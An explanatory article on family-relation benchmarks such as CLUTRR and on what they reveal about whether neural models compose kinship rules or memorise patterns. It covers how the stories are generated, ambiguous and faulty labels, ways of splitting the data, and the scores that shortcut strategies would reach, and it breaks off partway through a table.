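# Family-relation tests of compositional generalisation: do neural models learn rules or memorise patterns?

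## What a family-relation test asks, and what it would mean to learn the rules

In a family-relation test, a neural network receives a few facts about who is related to whom and has to name a relation that the facts imply but do not state. Researchers use such tests to study compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. The best-known version is *CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of short stories about invented families. In one story, Frank goes to the park with his father, Brett, and phones his brother, Boyd. Boyd goes to a baseball game with his son, Jim. The model has to work out how Brett is related to Jim.

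One story states three relations: Frank's father is Brett, Frank's brother is Boyd, and Boyd's son is Jim. Most readers see at once that Brett is Jim's grandfather, but working it out on paper takes several steps. Each relation is a link from one person to another, and two of the links must be reversed to get from Jim to Brett. Boyd is a man and Jim is his son, so Jim's father is Boyd. Frank is a man and Boyd is his brother, so Boyd's brother is Frank. The link from Frank to his father already points the right way. The resulting relation chain is father, brother, father. Its chain length, usually written k, is 3 because the story states three relations.

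A composition rule turns two relations into one. The father of one's brother is one's father, so Brett is Boyd's father, and the chain shrinks to father, father. The father of one's father is one's grandfather, so Brett is Jim's grandfather. The chain can also be reduced from the other end. The brother of one's father is one's uncle, so Frank is Jim's uncle, and that uncle's father is again Jim's grandfather. Both routes take two compositions, and a chain of length k takes k−1.

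The route through "uncle" is less safe, though, because an uncle can also be an aunt's husband, whose father is not Jim's grandfather. The step works here only because Frank is a brother of Jim's father. Sinha and colleagues' full table of composition rules has no entry for an uncle's father, so a solver limited to that table can get from "father's brother" to "uncle" but no further, and has to start at Brett's end of the chain instead. Half-siblings cause trouble too. *Less but Sufficient* (2026) classes 2,307 CLUTRR questions as unambiguous, but only 330 of them also avoid the assumption that two children of one parent are full siblings. A model that learns the rules of such a benchmark learns a simplified version of kinship.

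The table has sixteen rules in gender-neutral form, such as "a parent's parent is a grandparent". Fifteen of them split into four each, according to the sex of the middle person and the sex of the last. The rule for a child's spouse gives only two, son's wife and daughter's husband, if every couple is a man and a woman. The total is 62, which matches Mohsenvand's count for the benchmark in *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026).

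### Three ways to reach the answer

A model could answer correctly about Brett and Jim by using any of at least three strategies, which would lead to different results on chains it has not seen.

A model could memorise whole chains with their answers. It would store "father, brother, father" as a single item with the answer "grandfather", without using the fact that a father's father is a grandfather. The number of chains to memorise rises quickly with length. Sinha and colleagues count 20 possible chains of length 1, 58 of length 2 and 236 of length 3. If the number kept growing about fourfold with each added relation, there would be around four million chains of length 10. A model that only memorised should be right on every chain from its training, but it would have to guess on any other, whether that chain was of a familiar length or longer than any it had seen.

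A model could instead use a shortcut, such as counting generations, that often gives the right answer without composing the relations. In Jim's chain, "father" goes up one generation, "brother" stays level and "father" goes up one more. The person at the end is a man two generations up, so the answer is "grandfather". But counting doesn't distinguish a father from an uncle, since both are men one generation up. A model that counted would do well on many unseen chains, and its mistakes would be recognisable because it would confuse fathers with uncles but hardly ever with nieces. Counting also works on chains of any length, so the model's accuracy on long chains could stay well above chance even if it never composed any relations. Other shortcuts would work less well as the chains grow.

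Sinha and colleagues found a hint of something like this. They trained a recurrent network, which reads a story word by word, on stories that contained only the facts needed for the answer. It got 58% of similar test stories right, and 76% when the test stories also contained unnecessary facts. They guessed that the extra sentences revealed things such as a character's sex. Whatever the cause, a model that was only composing relations should not have benefited from them.

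The remaining strategy is to learn the two-relation rules and apply them repeatedly, as in the worked example. If training covered every rule, a model that does this should solve unseen chains as well as familiar ones. It should also be able to solve longer chains, though not necessarily perfectly. If each composition succeeds with probability p, and errors are independent and never cancel out, the model solves a chain of length k with probability p<sup>k−1</sup>. At p = 0.98, that is 98% for length 2 and about 83% for length 10. A model missing one rule would instead make errors only on chains that cannot be solved without that rule, whatever their length.

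Falling accuracy on longer chains is weak evidence against rules, because people who presumably know the rules can show the same decline. Crowd workers under a time limit solved 85% of CLUTRR stories of length 2 and 41% of those of length 6, while trained evaluators with unlimited time solved all of them. A success rate of 85% per composition would give 44% at length 6, close to the crowd workers' result, but 61% at length 4, where they solved only 48%. A sudden collapse just past the longest training chain would be harder to reconcile with rules than a gradual decline. A network may well mix the strategies, using rules for common pairs of relations and memory for the rest.

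### Systematicity

The contrast between memorising and using rules is older than these tests. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn used it in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* to argue against connectionism, the view that networks of simple units with weighted connections do the thinking in a mind. They noted that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Someone who had learned English from an enormous phrase book might know one sentence and not the other, because each entry is learned separately. Fodor and Pylyshyn used the term systematicity for the property that real speakers have and the phrase-book learner lacks.

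They thought that inference has it too. Nobody can infer P from "P and Q and R" but fail to infer it from "P and Q". They argued that a connectionist network could, because nothing in its design ties the unit for one premise to the unit for the other. It might handle premises with one, three or five parts and fail on those with two, four or six. The counterpart in a family-relation test would be a model that solves chains of length 2 and 4 but not 3.

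Connectionists disputed the premise. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that the critique assumes networks without structured representations, when many researchers were already trying to build structure into them. Pollack, Smolensky, Chalmers and others offered working models, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) judged it generally unclear whether these models met the challenge. Part of the difficulty was how Fodor and Pylyshyn had framed the challenge, which *Systematicity redux* describes as a dilemma. If a network cannot explain systematicity, it is inadequate as a theory of the mind, but if it does so by implementing a "language of thought", in which thoughts have parts much as sentences do, it is no alternative to the older theory. The second half of the dilemma hardly matters for a family-relation test, because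 a network that implements a rule table has learned the rules, whether or not that helps the case for connectionism.

Machine-learning researchers took from the debate a property they could measure. Systematic generalisation means solving new combinations of parts after training on all the parts but only some of their combinations. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested it on recurrent networks that translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. When they set aside a random fifth of their 20,910 commands for testing, the best network got 99.8% of them right. But the training set contained the pieces of those commands many times in other combinations. When they trained on commands that need up to 22 actions and tested on those that need 24 to 48, the best accuracy was 20.8%.

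In their most direct test of systematicity, the networks saw "jump" only by itself in training, alongside all the combinations of "walk", "run" and "look". The best network then got 1.2% of the combined "jump" commands right. When "turn left" was the command shown only by itself, accuracy was 90.3%, apparently because the left-turn action also occurs in many other commands. Adding eight combined "jump" commands to training raised accuracy on "jump" to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%. A learner that understood what "twice" does to any verb would not have needed these examples. Even in the "turn left" test, one network handled "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left", which is the sort of gap Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind.

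These networks did very well on commands they had never seen, so they were not simply memorising. They recombined familiar pieces when the test resembled the training, which Lake and Baroni call "mix-and-match", but they did not learn a rule that carries over to a new word or a greater length.

### Why families

Kinship suits this question because its rules are few and familiar, and a program can work out the answer to any chain of relations. An experimenter can invent a new family for every story, so the model can't rely on anything it has stored about particular people. The chains can also be made as long as the experimenter likes without adding rules.

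Researchers were already testing neural networks on family relations before Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) used two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. The trees contained 104 facts across twelve relations (father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece). Given a person and a relation, such as Colin and "aunt", the network had to switch on the unit for every person who fits. Hinton trained it twice, from different random starting weights, on 100 of the facts and tested it on the other four. It got all four right in one run and three in the other.

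The test had only eight answers, and the paper is better known for what Hinton found inside the network. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input contained no information about which people were alike. All 24 units fed into a layer of only six, which forced the network to describe people by shared features. One of the six units mainly separated English from Italian people. Another encoded generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and another encoded the branch of the family. None encoded sex. Hinton's explanation was that each of the twelve relation words already determines the sex of the person in the answer, and one of the six units for relations only predicted that person's sex.

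Plain memorising cannot explain the seven right answers. In training, the person in each withheld fact had appeared with other answers and never with the correct one, so direct association would have favoured the wrong answers. But the network did not have to compose anything to answer correctly. Nationality, generation and branch, together with the relation word, greatly narrow the candidates, and every fact in the first tree has an analogous one in the second. In all four test cases, the correct person's counterpart in the other tree was also slightly active. This looks closer to the generation-counting shortcut than to a rule table, although the features it uses do organise a family.

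The network also couldn't take in a new family, because its input units stood for 24 particular people. It used separate representations for the same person as the subject of a question and as an answer. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to this device, which Hinton also used in later work. They argued that if "John as the one who loves" and "John as the one who is loved" are unrelated items, it is a mystery why anyone who can think of one can think of the other. Researchers continued to use family tasks, and in *Learning hierarchical structures with Linear Relational Embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton reported better generalisation on one than any earlier published method had achieved.

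Inductive logic programming is a separate line of research that aims to learn the rules themselves. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues, 2021) describes it as machine learning in which both the data and the result are logical statements. The learner receives background knowledge and examples of the relation to be learned, then searches for a set of rules that covers the examples and generalises beyond them. Given several families with their fathers listed, and the fact that Brett is Jim's grandfather while Frank is not, it might return this rule: Y is X's grandfather if some Z is X's father and Y is Z's father. X, Y and Z stand for anyone, so the rule applies unchanged to a new family. Because the system outputs its rules, one can read what it has learned. A neural network outputs a large set of weights instead, so its rules, if it has any, have to be inferred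 from its answers or extracted from the weights.

CLUTRR combines the two lines of research. Sinha and colleagues took family inference, by then a classic exercise in inductive logic programming, and put it into prose for neural networks. They trained the networks on short chains of family relations and tested them on longer ones. Every model they tried became less accurate as the chains grew.

A network can learn the whole table. Mohsenvand trained one on CLUTRR from answers alone, giving it each story's relations as a labelled graph instead of prose. It learned exactly the 62 rules and was right on every story of five to ten relations. The design helps a great deal because the network keeps a record for every pair of people and updates it through a third person, much as Frank links Boyd to Brett. This built in the repeated composing, so the network only had to learn which two relations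 make which third. The nine stories it missed were all short, and for each one the benchmark's own rules give two different answers.

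## Generating the stories and checking the answers

A program writes CLUTRR's stories. It generates a family, picks one relation in it to ask about, finds a set of facts that imply that relation, and turns the facts into prose. A tester can therefore produce any number of questions at any chain length, each with an answer. Other answers sometimes fit the story too, and anyone judging a score needs to know how often that happens.

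### From a family to a story

The program begins with a family tree that records only marriages, parents and children. The tester sets how many generations the tree has, how many children people have and how likely they are to marry. For the example story, suppose the tree contains Brett, his sons Frank and Boyd, and Boyd's son Jim. The program applies the composition rules repeatedly to fill in the other relations. A parent's child is a sibling, so Frank and Boyd are brothers. A parent's parent is a grandparent, so Brett is Jim's grandfather.

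Next, the program picks one of these relations at random as the target. Say it picks "Brett is Jim's grandfather".

The third step is backward chaining, a method from logic programming that starts with a conclusion and replaces it with premises that would establish it. The rule for a parent's parent replaces the target, "Brett is Jim's grandfather", with "Boyd is Jim's father" and "Brett is Boyd's father". The program then randomly picks one of these facts and a rule that could produce it. Suppose it picks the second fact and the rule that a sibling's parent is one's own parent. "Brett is Boyd's father" then becomes "Frank is Boyd's brother" and "Brett is Frank's father". The three remaining facts form the story's relation chain.

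CLUTRR's program runs for a fixed number of rounds to produce a chain of a chosen length, whereas an ordinary theorem prover would stop as soon as it had a proof. Sinha and colleagues put the number of rounds at k, but each replacement adds only one fact, so k facts take k−1 replacements. A solver has to carry out the same k−1 compositions in the other direction.

*Introducing CLUTRR*, the benchmark's web page, describes this stage more loosely as taking a path of k links through the family. The two descriptions are not quite equivalent, because a chain built backwards from the rules can always be reduced in at least one order, while a random path might not be reducible at all. For example, "father, brother, son" leads to a cousin, and CLUTRR has no label for cousins.

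The last step turns the three facts into prose. *Compositional Language Understanding with Text-based Relational Reasoning* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2018) describes a prototype that used two or three stock sentences per relation, such as "A is the wife of B". For the 2019 benchmark, crowd workers earned 50 cents for each short story they wrote around a given set of facts. They had to mention every given fact and leave out the one those facts implied. Frank's trip to the park and his phone call to Boyd come from a paraphrase of two facts, and Boyd's baseball game with Jim comes from a paraphrase of one. The program filled in the names and joined the paraphrases.

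The workers wrote 6,016 paraphrases: 1,868 for the 20 chains of length 1, 1,890 for the 58 chains of length 2, and 2,258 for the 236 chains of length 3. That is an average of about 93 paraphrases for each chain of length 1 but fewer than ten for each chain of length 3. Other workers then reviewed the paraphrases, and the benchmark uses only the 79% (roughly 4,750) that every reviewer accepted.

Sinha and colleagues stopped at length 3 because the number of possible chains grows quickly and workers found it hard to write good long stories. Longer stories are made by joining shorter ones, so a story of ten relations needs at least four pieces. The result can read oddly, with a party in one sentence and a rental car in the next. But joining stories this way is useful for testing, because a long story has more sentences to connect while the sentences themselves are no harder than those in a short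 one.

### Names, labels and noise

The program picks each story's names at random from a list of 300 common English names. For most of their models, Sinha and colleagues also replaced each name with a numbered placeholder and shuffled the numbers for every story. If they had numbered the characters in order of appearance, a model could have learned to rely on the numbers.

Numbered placeholders also remove the clue to a character's sex that a name such as "Brett" gives. This matters because CLUTRR's labels distinguish men from women. The model then has to get a character's sex from a pronoun or a word such as "father", and these are sometimes wrong in the stories. One sample story in the 2019 paper contains the phrase "Kenneth and her mom", although the accompanying data list Kenneth as male.

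The model gets the two names in a fixed order, with no written question, and chooses one label from a list, so the correct label is "grandfather" for Jim followed by Brett and "grandson" for Brett followed by Jim. Sinha and colleagues avoided written questions because the phrasing could give away something about the answer.

A story can also contain noise facts, which the solver doesn't need. CLUTRR has three types, which differ in how they connect to the chain:

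- Supporting facts form a detour that leaves the chain and rejoins it. If Frank has a sister, Anna, and Anna's father is Brett, a solver could go from Frank to Brett through Anna and still get the right answer.
- Irrelevant facts form a dead end attached to the chain, such as a sister of Brett's who plays no further part.
- Disconnected facts concern people with no link to the chain at all.

The 2018 prototype instead added eight distracting sentences per character, about things like jobs, hobbies and political views. These are easier to ignore in principle, because none mentions a family relation.

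Anyone who downloads ready-made data should check which type of noise it contains, because the documentation is inconsistent. The CLUTRR generator's README describes task 2 as having supporting facts and task 3 as having irrelevant ones. The *Dataset Card for CLUTRR*, which accompanies a public copy of the data, reverses them. But the card also lists task 2 as the training data for the split named "sup", so the README is probably right. The generator can also produce a memory task, which asks for a relation that the story states outright. Testers can use it to check whether a model can read the stories before they test whether it can compose relations.

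### How well people do

Sinha and colleagues had people solve CLUTRR stories without noise facts. Crowd workers, who had a time limit, did far worse on the longer stories than trained annotators, who had no time limit and got everything right.

The time limit can't explain much of the gap. The crowd workers had 30 minutes per puzzle but took 1 minute 23 seconds on average. The trained annotators took about 6 minutes and had pen and paper. So the crowd workers' lower scores seem to reflect what people manage when they hurry, and a model that beats those scores has not necessarily done anything people find difficult.

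The perfect score is also somewhat suspect, because it means the annotators chose the benchmark's label every time, including on any questions where the story allowed another answer. They may have learned the benchmark's conventions, or just taken the most obvious reading of each family.

### Rules that real families break

Sinha and colleagues chose their rules to avoid ambiguity, and each pair of relations in the table has at most one result. But real families don't always follow the table. Here are all sixteen rules in gender-neutral form, with the other relations that could be true.

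| Composition | CLUTRR's answer | What else it could be |
|---|---|---|
| child's grandparent | parent | parent-in-law |
| child's uncle or aunt | sibling | sibling-in-law |
| spouse's child | child | stepchild |
| spouse's grandchild | grandchild | step-grandchild |
| parent's child | sibling | half-sibling |
| child's sibling | child | child of the other parent only |
| grandchild's sibling | grandchild | grandchild of another family only |
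| sibling's parent | parent | parent of a half-sibling only |
| sibling's grandparent | grandparent | grandparent of a half-sibling only |
| sibling's sibling | sibling | no blood relation, if both are half-siblings |
| parent's parent | grandparent | – |
| child's child | grandchild | – |
| parent's sibling | uncle or aunt | – |
| sibling's child | nephew or niece | – |
| child's spouse | son- or daughter-in-law | – |
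| spouse's parent | father- or mother-in-law | – |

The first two rows are the most troublesome because they fail in ordinary families. Most children have two grandfathers, and only one of them is their father's father. *Extracting and Following Paths for Robust Relational Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the benchmark. Chester has a son, Hampton, whose sister Serena buys a tie for her grandfather, Orville. From the story, Orville could be either Chester's father or his father-in-law.

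The rule about a child's uncle has the same problem, which affects the first length-2 sample puzzle in Sinha and colleagues' paper. Charles has a son called Christopher, and Randolph has a nephew called Christopher. The official answer is that Randolph is Charles's brother, but he could equally be the brother of Christopher's mother. That would make him Charles's brother-in-law, which is also on the paper's list of labels.

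This rule can even contradict the story it helped to produce. In a sample puzzle of length 5, Kristin is the mother of Brad, whose sister Diane has a father called Elmer. Elmer's brother is Steven, and Steven's son is Bradford. The correct answer for Bradford's relation to Kristin is "nephew". In the only derivation the table allows, Steven is the uncle of Kristin's son, so he is Kristin's brother, and his son is her nephew. But if Brad and Diane are full siblings, as the benchmark assumes, Elmer is the father of Kristin's children and Steven is her brother-in-law. The final label is right, but a tester who graded the steps against the table would mark a correct step as wrong.

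The table doesn't model step-relations or half-siblings, although families with them are less common but not rare. A wife's child may be her husband's stepchild. Two brothers who share only a mother have different fathers, so a brother's father is not always one's own.

In *Less but Sufficient*, Jwa and colleagues measured how many of 4,361 test questions, with chains of 2 to 8 relations, are affected. They set aside the roughly 47% that involve one of the first four rules in the table and classed the other 2,307 as unambiguous. Their appendix names the compositions in reverse, so "child of a grandparent" means the grandparent of one's child. This is the only reading that fits, because CLUTRR has no rule for a grandparent's child.

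Of the 2,307, the 330 that would still hold if half-siblings were possible all have just two facts. This is because the six rules in the table without an alternative take only parents, children, spouses and siblings as inputs, and produce only grandparents, grandchildren, uncles, aunts, nephews, nieces and in-laws. None of these results can be an input to any of the six, so those rules can't be applied one after another. Any chain of three or more relations therefore has to use a rule that fails in some families.

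A tester can't solve this problem by keeping only the strictly unambiguous questions, because that would leave no chains longer than two, and the benchmark is meant to test longer chains. The tester could instead state a convention, for example that "brother" always means a full brother and that all of a person's children have the same two parents. This would remove the ambiguity about half-siblings and stepchildren, but not the ambiguity in the Chester and Orville example, where the story would still have to specify which side of the family the grandfather is on.

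A model trained on CLUTRR can learn from the labels which of several reasonable answers the benchmark counts as correct, so the ambiguity is mostly a convention to learn. A language model without that training, relying on general knowledge of families, may give a different but sensible answer and be marked wrong.

### Stories that state the wrong facts

Some questions are wrong for the simpler reason that the prose doesn't match the facts behind it. In *LLMs can sanitize annotations!*, CLUTRR's lead author, Koustuv Sinha, discusses a story that a user reported. Kathleen is meeting her father, Henry. Howard goes to look at cars with his son, Wayne, and likes to spend time with his aunt, Kathleen. The benchmark lists Henry as Wayne's father, but in the story he is Wayne's great-grandfather.

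The error is in the sentence about the cars. The program was supposed to state that Howard is Wayne's son, but it used a paraphrase whose writer had swapped the two people, so the story made Wayne the son. The program's logic was sound, and its answer is correct for the family it had generated.

Sinha looked for more paraphrases like this by having language models name the relations in each one and comparing their answers with the official labels. The better of the two models, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, matched about 78% of the labels. Most of the mismatches were model errors, though. Sinha checked 127 single-relation paraphrases for which the other model, Google's Flan-T5, had given an answer that differed from the label, and only 23% of the paraphrases contained a real error. Three quarters of those errors were swapped roles.

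Flan-T5 disagreed with about 10% of the single-relation paraphrases. If it caught all the faulty ones, these figures suggest that a little over 2% of all single-relation paraphrases were faulty. The errors add up in longer stories. If a program built ten-relation stories entirely from single-relation paraphrases, and 2.3% of those were faulty, about a fifth of the stories would contain at least one faulty piece. Not every faulty piece changes the answer, but accuracy on such a test set would still fall with chain length, even for a reader that never made a mistake in composing the relations.

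Sinha released a cleaned set of paraphrases as version 1.3, which is better but still contains errors. *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* (2023) reports 16 of them. They came to light because the system being tested used a language model to read the facts and a logic program to work out the answer. In nine cases, a noise fact had the wrong person's name. Five came from impossible families, such as one in which a girl's aunt is married to the girl's father and so should have been her mother. One question was labelled "mother" instead of "mother-in-law". The last relied on a sentence saying that someone had two grandsons, from which the reader had to assume that they were brothers, although they could have been cousins.

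### Different lists of labels

Papers that report results on CLUTRR don't all use the same relations. The 2018 prototype had 15, with no uncles, aunts, nephews or nieces. The 2019 paper, Jwa and colleagues, and *Neural Compositional Rule Learning for Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2023) all report 22, while Mohsenvand reports 20 and the dataset card has 21. In *Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (2020), the family graph has only nine types of link, which are the same for male and female relatives.

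The rule table explains most of the variation in these counts. Its rules produce nine relations, or 18 when male and female terms are counted separately. Husband and wife, which appear only as inputs, bring the total to 20. The paper's list of 22 adds brother-in-law and sister-in-law, which no rule mentions. The card's list of 21 includes sister-in-law but not brother-in-law. So four of the 22 labels can never be the correct answer to a question that requires composing relations.

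These differences affect scores. A model that confuses aunts with uncles loses marks under 20 labels but not under nine. The list also affects whether some questions are ambiguous. With 22 labels, Randolph could be Charles's brother or his brother-in-law. With the card's 21, the only possible label is "brother", but the same puzzle about a woman would still allow both "sister" and "sister-in-law". Accuracies from different lists are hard to compare unless someone rescores the answers on a common list.

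### Checks to run on the data

Before training a model, a tester should measure the accuracy of always giving the most frequent answer in the training data. If the 18 possible answers were equally common, this would score about 5.6%. Using the person's gender to narrow the choice to nine labels, then guessing, would score about 11%. The real figures depend on how the program picks its targets. A family with four children has twelve links from one sibling to another but only four from a child to its mother, so drawing evenly from all the links would favour "brother" and "sister". The mix of answers can also change with chain length, so each length needs its own baseline.

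The small test set also makes the scores imprecise. The released data for training on lengths 2 to 4 include 1,048 test questions across nine lengths, or about 116 per length. A score near 50% for a single length is therefore uncertain by about nine percentage points in either direction.

The next check is to run a solver that has the true rules and see whether it answers every question correctly. The solver has to try every order of composition, because some orders produce a pair that has no rule. For example, the table has no rule for a sibling's uncle, so the solver can reduce "brother, father, brother" only by combining the first two relations before the third. An efficient way to cover every order is to take each stretch of neighbouring relations, starting with pairs, and record everything it can reduce to. A chain of ten relations has only 45 such stretches.

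Jwa and colleagues checked the labels with a solver that used the benchmark's own rules. For 158 of their 4,361 questions, the shortest path between the two people could not be reduced to a single relation. A longer path worked for 149 of these, leaving nine with no derivation. The solver matched the official label on 99.2% of all questions, missing about 35. Only one of these misses was among the 2,307 unambiguous questions. A model that scores 99% on this set has therefore done about as well as the rules, so there is little point in trying to raise its score further.

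The solver should use the benchmark's own table of kinship rules, even if a better one exists. *Improved Logical Reasoning of Language Models via Differentiable Symbolic Programming* (2023) uses 92 handwritten kinship rules, compared with the benchmark's 62. A larger table may be closer to real kinship, but it can also derive answers that the benchmark doesn't accept, so a disagreement between the solver and the label would no longer point to a mistake in the data.

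A solver that works from the program's own facts will also miss every error in the prose. It would pass the question about Henry and Wayne, since the facts behind that story were correct. To catch such cases, someone has to extract the relations from the text, by hand or with a language model, and compare them with the original facts. One of the stories that Zhang and colleagues list has a grandfather called Elizabeth, so a sample of stories at every length is worth reading even with this check.

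That story is also a good test of the last check, counting the questions with two derivable answers. Nicholas's wife, Hessie, has a daughter, Maymie, who bakes a cake for her grandfather. If the solver starts from Nicholas's end of the chain, his wife's child is his child, and his child's grandfather is his father. If it starts from the other end, Hessie's child's grandfather is her father, and Nicholas's wife's father is his father-in-law. Both derivations follow the table. A solver that records every relation each stretch of the chain can reduce to will find both answers, but one that stops at the first will miss the second.

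Chester's question would still pass, because the table derives only "father" for Orville. To find questions like that, the tester can flag every question whose chain needs one of the first two rules in the table above, or search for small families that fit all the stated facts and see whether the answer differs between them. Zhang and colleagues let a system give more than one relation when a story allows it. For a model that can give only one, the tester can accept either answer, or report the score with and without the flagged questions at each chain length.

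## Choosing what to withhold from training

A score on a family-relation test is hard to interpret without knowing how the test stories differ from the training stories. If the test stories were close copies of the training stories, a model that had memorised the training stories would do as well as one that had learned the rules. Sinha and colleagues withhold from training some of the paraphrases, some of the relation chains, and every chain above a chosen length.

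### Paraphrases, chains and lengths

Reserving 20% of the crowd workers' paraphrases for the test stories catches a model that has memorised sentences. If it has linked the wording of one story about a baseball game to the answer "grandfather", that link won't help when the wording is new. But a model that reads well and has memorised the chain "father, brother, father" would still answer correctly, because the new wording describes a chain it saw in training.

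To detect a model that has memorised chains, Sinha and colleagues also withhold 10% of the chains longer than two relations. This removes about 24 of the 236 chains of length 3 from training, so a lookup table would have no entry for them. Testers should report scores on the withheld chains separately, because if the length-3 test stories came evenly from all 236 chains, a model that had memorised the other 90% would get about 90% right.

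Even the separate score is a fairly weak test, because most chains closely resemble others. "Father, brother, father" and "mother, brother, father" both lead to a grandfather, so a model that has memorised one can answer the other by treating it as the closest chain it knows. When the program withholds chains at random, any given similar chain has a 90% chance of staying in the training data. Withholding whole groups of similar chains, such as all eight versions of "parent, sibling, parent", would prevent this.

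Chains of length 2 have to stay in training because each of them is a composition rule. The rule that a father's brother is an "uncle" is a fact about English, which a model can't deduce from the other rules. It might pick the rule up from a longer chain, such as "father, brother, brother", but then the test would also measure how well the model infers missing rules, not only how well it composes them. Sinha and colleagues count only 58 chains of length 2, although there are 62 rules, so some rules could be missing. The released data seem to be complete, though, since Mohsenvand's network learned all 62 rules from the two-relation stories alone.

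Some designs train only on two-relation stories. *Reason Popper-ly* (2026) uses 200 of them to learn and check rules, and keeps longer chains for evaluation only. A system that passes such a test can't have memorised the longer chains.

The usual way to split stories by length, meaning the number of relations to be combined, has two versions. One trains on lengths 2 and 3, the other on lengths 2 to 4, and both test on lengths 2 to 10. In the original experiments, Sinha and colleagues used 5,000 stories for each training length and 100 for each test length, and repeated everything ten times with new stories. The program can generate stories with any number of relations, so tests could go well beyond ten. Mohsenvand used simple template sentences about parents and children, training on contexts of up to 16 statements and testing on contexts of up to 1,000.

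In the released data for the length split, the validation stories, which developers use to choose between versions of a model, are only as long as the training stories. One of Mohsenvand's earlier versions learned around a hundred false rules in addition to the true ones. The problem did not show up on the validation stories, but the model got only 47% to 63% of the test stories right. Mohsenvand reports scoring four such versions on the test stories before settling on the final design. A tester can avoid this by setting aside some longer chains for development, say of lengths 5 and 6, and counting only lengths 7 to 10 as unseen.

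Every CLUTRR split trains and tests models on the same kind of problem, in which the answer comes from composing relations along a single path between two people. *When No Paths Lead to Rome* (2025) points out that the most successful neural methods exploit this. A model that passes the length split can follow longer paths than those in training, but it might still fail on a question that needs facts from two paths at once.

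### Interpolation and extrapolation

Gontier, Reddy and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Systematic Generalization in Neural Proof Generation with Transformers*, used a different split. They trained on 300,000 stories of lengths 2, 4 and 6, and tested on 10,000 stories of every length from 2 to 10. Lengths 3 and 5 test interpolation (new lengths between those seen in training), and lengths 7 to 10 test extrapolation (lengths beyond the longest training chain).

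The standard splits test only extrapolation, and adding interpolation makes failures easier to interpret. A model that had learned a separate lookup table for each length would fail at lengths 3 and 5 as badly as at 7, whereas one that had learned the rules but couldn't process long inputs would succeed at 3 and 5 and fail at longer lengths.

### What each strategy would score

A lookup table can't pass the length split, because the number of chains grows too quickly. At the fourfold growth assumed earlier, there would be about 960 chains of length 4, 16,000 of length 6, 260,000 of length 8 and around four million of length 10. These figures are illustrative, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact rate. Even if the number only doubled with each added relation, there would be 30,000 chains of length 10.

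Adding longer chains to the training data would not help a memorising model much. On the estimate that each added link quadruples the number of possible chains, 5,000 stories could cover at most 31% of length-6 chains and about 0.1% of length-10 chains. The model can only guess on the rest, and would get 6% to 11% of them right if the 18 possible answers are equally common.

The generation-counting shortcut does far better than that without composing anything. To work out its score, count a parent, uncle or aunt as one generation up, a grandparent as two up, a child as one down, a grandchild as two down, and siblings and spouses as level. Then add up the chain and note the sex of the last person, which the last relation word gives away. All sixteen rules in CLUTRR's table preserve this sum, so the shortcut finds the right generation for a chain of any length. What it can't always do is choose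 between relatives of the same generation and sex:

| Sum | Last person is a man | Last person is a woman |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | grandfather | grandmother |
| +1 | father, uncle or father-in-law | mother, aunt or mother-in-law |
| 0 | brother | sister |
| −1 | son, nephew or son-in-law | daughter, niece or daughter-in-law |
| −2 | grandson | granddaughter |

"Brother, father" leads to a father, "father, brother" to an uncle and "wife, father" to a father-in-law, but the shortcut can't distinguish them because all three go up one generation and end with a man. If it always picks the closest relative in such cases (father, mother, son or daughter), it gets 48 of the 62 composition rules right. It also gets ten of the 18 possible answers right, so if they are equally common, it scores 56% at both length 2 and length 10. Its real score could be higher, because the shortcut would do better on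 a test set with many brothers and sisters.

Here is what each strategy should score, assuming equally common answers and a model that reads every story correctly:

| Strategy | New wording, familiar chain | Withheld chain of length 3 | Lengths 3 and 5 after training on 2, 4 and 6 | Longer than any training chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised chains | 100% | 6–11% | 6–11% | 6–11% |
| Generation and sex | 56% | 56% | 56% | 56% |
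| Composition rules | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100%, or a gradual decline |
| Composition rules, but trouble with long inputs | 100% | 100% | 100% | low |

A tester should run the shortcut on the actual test set and report its score next to the model's. The twelve ambiguous answers alone give a sharper comparison, because the shortcut's score drops to 33% on them, while a model that has learned the rules should still get them all right.

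There is evidence that much cruder counting is enough to get some answers right. In *Graph-to-Table Interfaces Control Relational Generalisation*, Cagiano, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) turned each CLUTRR chain into a row of numbers and trained three standard classifiers on the rows. In one version, each row recorded only the length of the chain and how often each relation occurred in it, so "father, brother" and "brother, father" produced the same row, and the classifiers couldn't tell whose sex mattered. They were trained on lengths 2 and 3, with up to 80 examples per answer, and still got between 27% and 43% right on lengths 4 to 10.

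### How much of the test is already in the training data

Gontier and colleagues' first attempt shows how misleading a length split can be. On CLUTRR's original data, their models got about 99% right at lengths 2, 4 and 6 and about 0% at every other length, including 3 and 5. Guessing would have scored higher than 0%, which suggests that the failures had some cause other than memorising length by length, even though the pattern looked like a perfect case of it.

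The names were the cause, because these models wrote their answers as whole sentences, such as "Florence is the granddaughter of Betty", and between 64% and 79% of the names in the stories of other lengths had never occurred in training. By contrast, the test stories of lengths 2, 4 and 6 reused names, facts and whole inference steps from training stories of the same length.

Gontier and colleagues found this by measuring how much of each test proof also occurred in training. A proof is the list of steps that leads to the answer. One step might state that Gregorio is Natasha's brother and Natasha is Betty's granddaughter, so Gregorio is Betty's grandson. They then built two replacement test sets. The first used only names from the training data. The second replaced names with 20 placeholders, so that training could include every possible fact. They used the second set for their main experiments.

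| Test set | Whole proofs seen in training | Single steps | Facts | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, lengths 2, 4 and 6 | 99.6% at length 2, none at 4 and 6 | 99.6–100% | 100% | 100% |
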